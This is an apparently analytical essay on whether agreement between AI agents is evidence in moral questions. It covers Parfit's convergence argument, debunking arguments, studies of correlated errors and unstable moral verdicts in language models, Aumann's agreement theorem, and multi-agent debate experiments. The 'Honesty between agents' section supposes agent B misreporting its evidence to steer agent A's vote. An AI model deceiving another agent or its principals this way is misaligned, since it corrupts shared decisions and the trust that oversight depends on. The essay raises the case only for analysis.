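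Parfit gets from Kant to rule consequentialism by asking which principles everyone could rationally choose. Everyone has an impartial reason to choose the principles that would make things go best. Some people would be worse off under those principles, so they also have a personal reason to choose others. Parfit argues that this personal reason is never decisive, so even someone who would die under the best principles has sufficient reason to choose them. He then argues that somebody would lack sufficient reason to choose any significantly different principles. If so, the Kantian test selects the rule consequentialist's principles. He adds that nobody could reasonably reject the only principles everyone could rationally choose, so these principles also pass Scanlon's test.

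The main objection is that Parfit changed the theories to make them agree. Kant asked whether an agent could will that everyone act on the agent's own maxim, while Parfit asked instead what everyone could rationally choose. Scanlon let people object to a principle only on behalf of single individuals, and Parfit urged him to drop this restriction. But the restriction stops many small benefits from adding up to outweigh one person's heavy loss, and many contractualists hold their view partly for that reason. The philosopher Susan Wolf replied that the original theories express different values and unifying them would lose something important.

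Parfit could answer that the original versions had faults their own supporters should want to fix. The revised Kantian formula, for example, avoids some well-known counterexamples to Kant's. This is a fair reply for any change a Kantian would have accepted without knowing where it led. But one philosopher made all the changes, using the same judgments about cases and the same view of what people have reason to choose, so they do not look like three independent discoveries. Anyone who rejects the premise about impartial reasons loses much of the support for the convergence at once.

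Even if Parfit is right, A and B could accept his whole argument and still disagree. They would both favour the principles that make things go best, but at p = 0.5 they would differ over which project does that.

### Common causes and debunking

Sources can also agree because something caused them all to hold the same belief, whether or not it is true. Stegenga and Menon give the example of the mesosome, a new structure that researchers reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. The researchers prepared samples in several ways, saw the structure under both electron and light microscopes, purified it and ran biochemical tests. Most scientists now think it was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon also show that pieces of evidence that draw on different materials or theories can together support a claim less strongly than one of them does alone.

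Debunking arguments apply a similar idea to ethics. People who make them claim that a moral belief has a cause that would have produced it whether or not it was true. If evolution would make 99% of people think they should favour their own children, whatever the moral truth, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1. Their agreement is then no evidence for the belief, though the belief could still be true.

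The philosopher Sharon Street made the best-known argument of this kind in 2006, against moral realism. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If that influence was unrelated to independent moral truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to match them. A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street replies that the better scientific explanation is that caring for one's children helped them survive, whether or not it was right.

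Some realists accept this explanation and deny that it leaves a coincidence. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards valuing what helps them survive, so their values would roughly match the moral truth even though selection never tracked it. Critics object that this assumes a moral claim in order to defend moral beliefs. Enoch's defenders can answer that nobody can show eyesight is reliable without trusting some observations. That seems right, but we have a good account of how trees cause beliefs about trees, and the moral equivalent is much less clear.

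Other philosophers use debunking arguments against only some moral beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour relatives and allies, but does not easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. They conclude that the impartial belief is less vulnerable to debunking. Critics suggest that culture may have extended concern for relatives to strangers, which would give the impartial belief a debunking explanation too. The argument gives A little support against B, since both already care about strangers and differ over how much extra weight the badly off should get.

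Street herself concludes that moral truth depends on the attitudes of those who make moral judgments. On this view, shared evolutionary causes don't threaten moral knowledge, but they make agreement less impressive. Two AI agents that agreed because their developers trained them alike would have similar standards, but would not have discovered anything independent of them.

Agreement can also have value despite a common cause. If training explains half of the agreement between two agents, the other half may still be evidence. So it matters how much of their agreement has a shared cause, and researchers have begun to measure this for language models.

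### How independent language models are

The best measurements come from factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, to avoid counting models as dependent just because both know the right answer. In one set of 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

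When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models were too, even when their companies and architectures differed. The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But that cannot easily explain why two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

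Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to a value judgment, in which models rated job applicants. They simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used the models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak by any reasonable standard, so the 20% figure doesn't measure shared error alone.

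In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is inevitable, since every forecaster gets a surprising event wrong, but the study cites a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, three people would count as about 2.1 independent ones.

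Similarity in open-ended writing is harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

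*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity score of 0.8 means less than it seems to. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains to be explained, but nobody collected human answers for comparison. In the paper's own sample of 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors for time used a river, the rest used many rarer images, and changing the prompt increased diversity. An agent that asks several models for objections to its moral view may therefore get the same obvious objection from most of them, but could find others by asking differently.

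Reports of near-perfect agreement on moral values need careful interpretation. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. These figures appear to compare each model's totals for ten broad values, not its verdict on each dilemma. Two models that each chose fairness half the time would match on that total even if they never chose it in the same dilemma. The average for 47 human participants also correlated with the models' at 0.99, so the measure may not be sensitive enough to reveal many differences.

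Other studies find similar priorities with some variation. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models were strikingly uniform in ranking harm and fairness above authority, loyalty and purity, and describes their differences as matters of degree. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral scenarios previously given to a representative sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight than the Americans did to care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. Models from different companies differed systematically, and each company's larger models were further from the human results than its smaller ones.

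One possible common cause is the training data. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on mostly English text can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that this bias may persist in multilingual models. When humans and models agree on a moral question, we may therefore be partly counting the same evidence twice, since the models learned from what people wrote.

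### How stable one model's verdict is

Before counting a model's moral verdicts as evidence, we should check whether they are consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assign blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They then reworded the dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict and, in a smaller sample, changed how they asked for the verdict.

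| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, in three repeated runs | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive cue, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Free-form advice with no categories to choose from | 55.0% |

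Trivial edits had no more effect than repeating the question, but a change of viewpoint altered about a quarter of verdicts. Some persuasive cues add relevant information, such as the narrator admitting to having behaved this way before, so changing a verdict in response isn't necessarily a mistake. The free-form figure is also less reliable, because another model had to sort each answer into a category, and two human reviewers agreed on the category only 66% of the time.

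In one dilemma, a man questioned whether his girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. Several models can therefore share a sensitivity to wording as well as a moral outlook.

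On average, two models gave the same verdict on the same dilemma 70.8% of the time. After a change of viewpoint, a model agreed with its own earlier verdict only slightly more often, about 76% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between models could therefore come from instability within each model. Instability can also make dependent models look independent, because random variation lowers their rate of agreement but leaves any shared bias in place. Averaging each model's verdicts over many wordings would remove much of this variation and make comparisons between models more informative.

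Models designed to reason at length before answering were also inconsistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four such models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found that changing how they asked for a verdict changed the verdict 19.4% of the time. All of these are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Making models better witnesses

One easy precaution is to have each model record its verdict before it sees any other, since discussion gives models new reasons but also makes their final verdicts less independent. Using models with different histories would be more useful but more expensive. They would be trained on texts from different languages and moral traditions, and different people would decide which of their answers to reward. Diversity has a downside if it brings in worse judges, however, because a model whose moral reasoning is no better than a coin toss adds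 no evidence, even if its verdict is independent.

The differences between sources also need to be relevant. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues for an explanatory account of diversity, in which a new source adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far. Suppose ten models favour the badly off, perhaps because egalitarian writing dominated their training data. An eleventh model from a new company adds little if it learned from the same data. A better test is to train a model on texts with much of that writing removed and see whether it reaches the same view. If it doesn't, the egalitarian writing probably explains the agreement; otherwise the explanation is something else, perhaps a good argument or a deeper bias in human language.

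For factual questions, researchers can check independence directly. Kim and colleagues could count shared errors because they had an answer key, and forecasters can wait for the event. Moral questions have no agreed answer key. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly say that correctness is undefined for such judgments, so nobody can dismiss a model's sensitivity to wording as random variation around a true answer.

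Researchers could use substitutes for a moral answer key, but none is very good. They could select models whose factual errors have low correlations, though these models may have learned their moral views from similar human feedback. They could use human verdicts as the key, as Kim and colleagues did for job applicants, but humans may share the models' bias. They could use moral questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether slavery is wrong, but models make too few errors on these to compare. A and B face the same difficulty, because to find out whether their moral errors are correlated, they would first have to agree on which of their verdicts are errors.

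## What unlimited discussion can settle

A and B could try to find out which of their verdicts are errors by talking them through, and software agents can keep talking far longer than people can. Aumann's agreement theorem implies that honest, rational agents who begin with the same probabilities can't go on knowingly disagreeing about a fact. If the same reasoning applied to ethics, enough discussion would lead A and B to agree on how much the badly off should count.

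### Aumann's theorem

The theorem is about *Bayesian* agents, which give every claim a probability and revise it by the rules of probability when they get evidence. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, and its *posteriors* are its probabilities after seeing its evidence. A fact is *common knowledge* if both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two such agents share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors must match.

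Suppose there are nine equally likely scenarios, and project Q works only in scenarios 3 and 4. A learns from its evidence whether the true scenario is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. B learns from its evidence whether it is in the group 1–4, 5–8 or 9 alone. Each knows how the other's evidence divides up the scenarios, but not what the other learned. The true scenario is 1, so A knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and puts the probability that Q works at 1/3. B knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and puts the probability at 1/2.

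Each can even work out the other's estimate, since A would say 1/3 in every scenario B considers possible, and B would say 1/2 in every scenario A considers possible. But B can't rule out scenario 4, where A would know only that the scenario was 4, 5 or 6. A would then think B might know only that it was one of 5–8, and so put the probability at 0. B therefore doesn't know that A knows B's estimate. The estimates are not common knowledge, so the theorem allows them to differ.

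The proof starts with the smallest set of scenarios, M, that contains the true one and is made up of whole groups for A and also of whole groups for B. If A's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number, a, in each of A's groups within M. The probability that Q works given M is a weighted average of those estimates, so it also equals a. The same reasoning applied to B's groups shows that it equals b. Both agents calculate the probability given M from the same prior, so a = b. If their priors differed, each would have its own probability given M, and the last step would fail.

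Surprisingly, neither agent needs to know the other's evidence. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know.

### Agreeing by exchanging estimates

Aumann's theorem rules out a certain kind of disagreement but doesn't provide a method for resolving it. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed that agents can resolve it by taking turns announcing their estimates. If the number of possible states is finite, the agents reach the same estimate after finitely many announcements.

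In the example, A begins by announcing 1/3. That rules out 7–9, where A would have said 0, but B had already excluded those. B announces 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6, where B would have said 0. If A had seen 4–6, it would now conclude that the scenario was 4 and announce 1. But A has seen 1–3, so it announces 1/3 again. B learns from this that the scenario isn't 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3, so B also moves to 1/3.

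Before the conversation, A wanted P and B wanted Q. They still do after agreeing that the probability is 1/3, because A chooses Q only if the probability is above 2/3, and B chooses it at anything above 1/6.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that the agents in such a conversation need at most 1/(δε²) announcements, where ε is the gap between estimates that they will tolerate and δ is the probability of ending with a larger gap. Coming within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability therefore takes at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000, announcements. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know. Aaronson had expected the length of such conversations to explain why honest people go on disagreeing, but found that it didn't.

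This is because estimates spread out as agents learn more. An ignorant agent's estimate is close to its prior in every scenario, while an informed agent's is nearly 0 in some and nearly 1 in others, so the informed agent's squared estimate is higher on average. Aaronson shows that as long as the agents have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε, each announcement raises the larger of the two agents' averages by more than δε². Since the average can't exceed 1, the agents can make at most 1/(δε²) announcements before the chance of such a disagreement falls below δ.

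The announcements can also be very short. An agent can say only whether its estimate is above, below or close to that of an imaginary observer who hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of its own. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), though Aaronson's proof multiplies this by a constant of about 3,000, which he did not try to reduce.

The calculations behind each message are a more serious obstacle. Aaronson gives a procedure by which agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians, but the computation it requires grows exponentially as δ and ε shrink, and he concedes that it isn't practical. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates the number of steps in a similar procedure for two agents with a common prior, one question and a tolerance of 1/2 for both ε and δ. That number has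 more than ten trillion digits. A better procedure may exist, but the estimate means that the theorem's agents are not just faster versions of present software.

Hanson showed that when two Bayesians with a common prior exchange estimates, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. Aaronson gives the example of Alice and Bob arguing about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5% and Alice replies 90%. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Real arguments differ because people usually know in advance which side the other will still be on.

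### What more bandwidth changes

Agents that communicate fast can complete a thousand rounds of discussion in little time. They can also send each other their evidence, which can matter more than extra rounds, because agents can agree on an estimate without using what they jointly know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that agents agree on is also approximately correct.

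Suppose Q has two components, each equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2, and works only if the types match. A has inspected one component and B the other. Whichever type it saw, each agent reports a probability of 0.5 that Q works, so neither learns anything from the other's report. They agree on the probability at once, but A votes for P and B votes for Q. If each had instead reported the type it saw, they would have known whether Q works and voted for the same project.

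Unlimited discussion does not give agents a common prior. Suppose A starts with even odds that Q works, B starts with odds of 4:1 in favour, and they share all their evidence. Each multiplies its odds by the same likelihood ratio, so B's odds remain four times A's. If they have no evidence, their probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.8 however long they talk. With evidence of 1,000:1 in favour of Q, both probabilities rise above 0.99 and the difference hardly matters.

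When evidence is plentiful, agents can often reach agreement without a common prior, as long as they agree about what the evidence shows. Otherwise, more evidence can increase their disagreement. Suppose B takes widespread sympathy for the badly off as insight into what they deserve, while A takes it as a confused awareness that money does more good among the poor. Each new survey that finds such sympathy will make B more confident but won't change A's view.

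### Pooling evidence about P and Q

In the simplest version of the budget case, both agents have a prior of 0.5 and each runs its own trial of Q. A's result has a likelihood ratio of 1:4, which lowers A's probability to 0.2. B's result has a ratio of 4:1, which raises B's probability to 0.8. If the trials are independent, the agents can pool the results by multiplying the ratios. Each agent needs to announce its new probability only once, because the other can recover the ratio by dividing the new odds by the prior odds.

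| A's evidence | B's evidence | A alone | B alone | Pooled | A chooses | B chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 4:1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | P | Q |
| 1:4 | 16:1 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.80 | Q | Q |
| 1:4 | 1:2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 | P | P |

In the top row, the agents start 60 percentage points apart and end with the same probability, but both still vote as they would have before talking. In the middle row, stronger evidence from B persuades A to support Q, and in the bottom row, B gives up Q.

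Pooling evidence can give a different result from averaging estimates. In the middle row, the two estimates average about 0.57, at which A would still choose P, but the pooled evidence supports 0.8. If two agents each reach 0.8 from independent trials, both should move to 0.94, which is higher than either agent's original estimate.

A can predict the disagreement that remains in the top row before the conversation starts, because A knows that B will want Q if they settle on 0.5. By Hanson's test, this can't be a disagreement about a fact between Bayesians with a common prior. It comes from the weights, and the trials contain no evidence about those.

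### Extending the theorem to ethics

Perhaps the agents could apply the theorem to the weights directly. Suppose they disagree about whether the badly off deserve double weight, which A thinks improbable and B thinks probable. If the claim is a truth that both are trying to estimate, if they share a prior over such truths, and if each is rational and honest and this is common knowledge, then they can't knowingly go on giving it different probabilities. Every lasting moral disagreement would then be a sign of irrationality, dishonesty or distrust, but this conclusion depends on each of the premises.

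If a moral conviction is an attitude, as some antirealists hold, then the premise that moral claims are truths both agents estimate is false. Bosworth and Taylor (2020) reply in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?* that people still take their moral views to be true, and that Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that what agents agree on is correct. This reply isn't enough, because the theorem also requires the agents to be estimating the same thing, and they aren't if each uses "better" to mean "better by my standard".

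Bosworth and Taylor themselves reach a similar position. They compare claims about the good to *indexical* claims, whose content depends on who makes them. If someone tells you "I live in the United Kingdom", you learn where the speaker lives, but it would be absurd to become more confident that you live there too. Similarly, A could learn that B values helping the badly off without gaining any reason to value it more.

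Bosworth and Taylor argue that reasons for a moral claim run out. A person asked why unemployment is bad may say that it makes people dissatisfied with their lives. If asked why that is bad, they can eventually only answer that it just is, much as they could only say "I know" if asked how they know that they are the one speaking. But justifications in arithmetic also stop somewhere, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is about the speaker. The proposal is a possible account of moral claims, but the regress does little to establish it. Bosworth and Taylor also admit that few people think of their own values this way. For example, a Christian is unlikely to regard a Muslim's basic religious belief as correct from the Muslim's perspective.

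Even on the indexical view, discussion can settle factual questions. Bosworth and Taylor write that agents may differ over whether pain is bad, but not over whether unemployment causes it.

### Where priors come from

Economists have argued most about the premise of a common prior. Aumann defended it by arguing that people with exactly the same information should believe the same things. The assumption is stronger than it looks because, as Aaronson points out, a common prior would include common probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. Someone who says that A and B simply weigh moral intuitions differently is therefore denying that A and B share a prior.

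Hanson argues that two agents can rationally keep different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from. In a 2006 paper that Bosworth and Taylor discuss, he asks what you would do if you firmly believed that fleas sing, then learned that the belief came from an experiment that had altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief would seem irrational. He generalises the point with the idea of a *pre-prior*, which covers the different priors an agent might have ended up with and how it might have acquired them. Agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors should then agree enough to reach the same posteriors.

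The thought experiment is almost realistic for AI agents. Suppose a developer had two sets of training texts, one favouring equal weight and one favouring double weight, and tossed a coin to decide which agent to train on which set. If the coin had landed the other way, A would now hold B's view. If A accepts that the toss had nothing to do with the moral truth, it is hard to see how A could justify preferring its own prior just because it is its own.

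That gives A a reason to lose confidence in its prior, but no way to choose another. The agents would need a shared pre-prior for that, and they would again have to ask where it came from. They may also disagree about origins. A might say that the texts it learned from contained better arguments. Bosworth and Taylor suggest giving more weight to moral views from cultures where free discussion flourished. But to know that free discussion leads people towards moral truth, and not just towards liberal opinions, we would already need some way to recognise moral truth.

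Aaronson rejects the common prior, even as an idealisation. He doubts that anything could determine what it is. Our genes can't, because a prior is supposed to cover even the possibility of being a different creature. The mathematical rule of giving higher probability to whatever a shorter computer program can produce isn't neutral either, because program length depends on the programming language. He also thinks that an agent's prior is part of what makes it that agent. Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior, and still have no reason to believe it. He does not conclude that all priors are equally rational, since the word "rational" would then mean nothing.

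Hanson's argument is more convincing against an agent that concedes its starting point was arbitrary than against one that regards its values as its own. Many people regard their deepest moral commitments as their own, but few feel that way about their guesses about whether an aid project will work.

### Honesty between agents with different values

The remaining premise, that the agents are honest and know each other to be honest, is harder to satisfy when their values differ. In the top row of the table, A's evidence is 1:4 and B's is 4:1. If B tells the truth, they settle on a probability of 0.5 and A votes for P. If B claims 16:1 instead, A calculates 0.8 and votes for Q. B gets the project it prefers, and A unknowingly votes against its own standard.

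A can expect this. If A therefore ignores everything B reports, its probability stays at 0.2 and it votes for P, even when B really has evidence of 16:1 and both would prefer Q. Their moral disagreement then prevents them from settling a factual one. Bandwidth helps here because B can send the trial records for A to check, but it helps less if B can choose which trials to send.

Agents can also mislead each other without lying. Bosworth and Taylor describe how negotiators of the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland relied on the phrase "gave up violence". Unionists took it to mean that Sinn Féin had agreed to the decommissioning of weapons, which it had not. The ambiguity helped the negotiators get the consent they wanted, but it left the parties believing different things about what they had agreed to.

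The theorem still holds approximately if agents are not quite certain of each other's honesty. Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, cite a result that two agents' estimates can differ only a little if each is nearly sure that the other is honest and rational, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on. They suggest that distrust may help explain polarisation in the United States. If people trust members of their own party to seek the truth but don't trust their opponents to do so, views will converge within each party but not between them.

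### Agreement on policy but not on the good

Bosworth and Taylor use the theorem to challenge political liberals such as Rawls, who expect reasonable people to go on disagreeing about the good life while agreeing on principles of justice. Liberals usually attribute the disagreement about the good life to people's different upbringings, the complexity of the subject, and vague language. But these would hinder agreement about justice too. Insincerity may be a bigger problem in discussions of justice, since people arguing over a law have a motive to exaggerate. If idealised citizens can overcome such obstacles when they discuss justice, a liberal has to explain why they can't when they discuss the good. Bosworth and Taylor think that only the indexical account of values can justify treating the two subjects differently.

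In their other paper, Taylor and Bosworth accept that perfectly rational people can have different values. They argue that such people would still agree on policy if they had a second kind of impartiality. Just as a good Bayesian gives no extra weight to evidence they found themselves, a "Good Liberal" gives no extra weight to their own values in public decisions. If everyone is both, and this is common knowledge, they can't persistently disagree about which policy is publicly justified. A libertarian and a socialist would settle on the same level of redistribution, though each might privately prefer another.

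For A and B, this would mean keeping their weights of 1 and 2 while agreeing how to divide the budget fairly between people who hold those weights. They would compromise by accepting the same standard of fairness, but impartiality alone does not determine which standard. At p = 0.5 the agents could average their weights to 1.5, which would send all the money to Q, or they could split the money evenly. These procedures give different answers, although neither favours a view because of who holds it. Taylor and Bosworth also note that readers could argue in the opposite direction, that if disagreement about policy seems reasonable, perhaps people are entitled to favour their own values after all.

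### Many agents and many objectives

Nayebi's paper extends Aaronson's approach to groups of humans and AI systems that need not share a prior. In an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi says that a common prior is unlikely even between two humans. The model, called ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement, has N agents and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective has a finite set of possible states and a function that scores each state between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages and update their expectations of each objective's score. They agree when, on every objective, every pair of agents has expectations within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

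The main negative result is that, for some objectives and priors, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents and ε is the disagreement allowed. For the same ε, this minimum is about 2,500 times as large for ten agents with 100 objectives as for two agents with one. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode "all human values" is intractable, and recommends seeking consensus on a small set of objectives.

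The general bound alone hardly supports such a strong conclusion. For 100 agents, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, ignoring the unknown constant that such bounds leave out. Computers can send that in a moment. The bound becomes impractically large if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every possible state of the world has its own objective.

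Differences in priors can require much more communication. Nayebi measures the distance ν between two priors by adding the differences between the probabilities they give each state. If A gives Q a 0.5 chance of working and B gives it 0.8, the distance is 0.3 for the state where Q works plus 0.3 for the state where it fails, or 0.6. For a class of methods in which beliefs change gradually and the agents first establish a common prior, the bound rises to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the number of states. If each state is described by 40 yes-or-no features, D is about a trillion. With ν = 0.6, even two agents with one objective would then need roughly 2.6 trillion bits, again ignoring the constant. Twenty more features would multiply that by about a million.

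Nayebi also proves that the agents can reach agreement. They exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, condition on that prior, and then proceed much as in Aaronson's method. This does not seem to help two agents who have no private evidence and start with priors of 0.5 and 0.8. Neither can tell the other anything that should change its belief, so one or both would have to adopt a new prior without any evidence for doing so.

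A more important limitation for moral disagreement is that everyone in the model estimates the same functions. A and B could use total welfare as one objective and welfare with double weight for the badly off as another. At p = 0.5 they agree perfectly on both, since each accepts that Q scores 250 by A's count and 500 by B's, before any rescaling to fit between 0 and 1. They therefore meet the model's definition of agreement with M = 2, but they still vote for different projects because the model has no rule for which objective should decide.

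### When to defer to a moral equal

Philosophers who study *peer disagreement* ask how to respond when someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning reaches a different conclusion. Their question doesn't assume a common prior, so it may suit A and B better than Aumann's theorem does.

In David Christensen's standard example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. This time, one calculates that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45. On a *conciliatory* view, both should become much less confident in their answers, and many people would say that each should now think the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a strong version, on which you should give a peer's judgment the same weight as your own. Otherwise, you could disagree with a peer a hundred times, assume each time that you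 were probably right, and conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking an answer.

On a *steadfast* view, you may sometimes keep your opinion despite the disagreement. Thomas Kelly argues that what matters is how well each person has responded to the evidence. If one friend added the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the figures on the bill support the first friend's answer, and splitting the difference ignores that evidence. Conciliationists reply that both friends feel they have added correctly, so the advice to trust the better reasoning is hard to follow. It is even harder to follow in a moral dispute, because A and B have no equivalent of a calculator with which to check afterwards who made the mistake.

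Elga thinks the conciliatory view requires less in ethics than it seems to, because people on opposite sides may not count each other as peers. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions that bear on abortion, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth has the same reason to discount Ann's view. Each is using the best evidence she thinks she has about the other's reliability, so neither is simply being stubborn.

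The same could happen to A and B if they disagreed about many other moral questions. If the weight were their only moral disagreement, each would have good reason to take the other's view of it seriously. Elga's argument therefore gives agents the strongest reason to conciliate when their moral views are already close.

Each agent could still check the other for contradictions, factual mistakes and unstable verdicts, since none of these checks relies on a disputed moral view. But two agents with weights of 1 and 2 could both pass every check, and each would then have to decide how much a careful opponent's disagreement should count.

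## What happens when language models discuss moral dilemmas

Researchers have begun to study how far language models defer to each other when they disagree about a moral question, by having them discuss dilemmas and recording every change of verdict. Because these models have no explicit weights like A's and B's, and the dilemmas have no agreed answers, the experiments can show what makes a model change its verdict but not whether the change was right.

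### Three models judge a thousand quarrels

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about posts from the Reddit forum they had used in their study of unstable verdicts. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, they picked the 1,000 that divided human commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

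In the parallel format, two models each write a verdict and a short explanation without seeing the other's. If the verdicts differ, they read each other's answers and try again, for up to four rounds. In the sequential format, the second model reads the first one's answer before giving its own. The instructions put finding the correct verdict first and warn against switching to an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

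The parallel debates went like this:

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

(The last pair's outcomes add up to 103%, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.)

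Discussion settled between 60% and 80% of the initial disagreements, depending on which models were paired. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, doing so in only six of 1,000 debates with Gemini, so nearly all the convergence between them came from Gemini. Before discussion, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in about four out of five dilemmas, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. The final verdicts in its debates were similar to its initial ones.

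The sequential debates make it hard to believe that GPT-4.1 simply had better arguments. When Claude answered first, the two models agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, up from 66% when neither could see the other's answer. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in the first round only 40% of the time. So GPT-4.1 readily adopted Claude's verdict when it saw that verdict before giving its own, but almost never did so after it had already answered.

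Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these two tendencies. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a particular verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and rose by a factor of 9.2 for each other model that had already given it in the current round. The corresponding figures were 4.4 and 1.03 for Claude, and 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini.

The 40% figure is odd because it is well below the 66% the two models reached without seeing each other's answers. Either reading GPT-4.1's verdict made Claude less likely to agree with it, or the sequential instructions changed the verdicts in some other way.

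When all three models took part, they reached consensus on almost every dilemma, but the verdict they agreed on also depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of debates ended with a verdict that blamed only the other party. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

These agreements fail the first-speaker test. A model that was very flexible at first became very rigid once it had committed to a verdict. The dilemmas may have been so contested that the reasons supported several verdicts about equally well, but that wouldn't explain this change.

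Some models didn't fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely changed its verdict in parallel debates and showed little tendency to copy earlier speakers in sequential ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, changed its verdict more often than any other model (45%) but still failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of its debates.

### Shared reasons or shared wording

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also checked whether models that agreed on a verdict gave similar reasons for it. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The similarity score is the number of values two explanations share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, score 3/7, or about 0.43.

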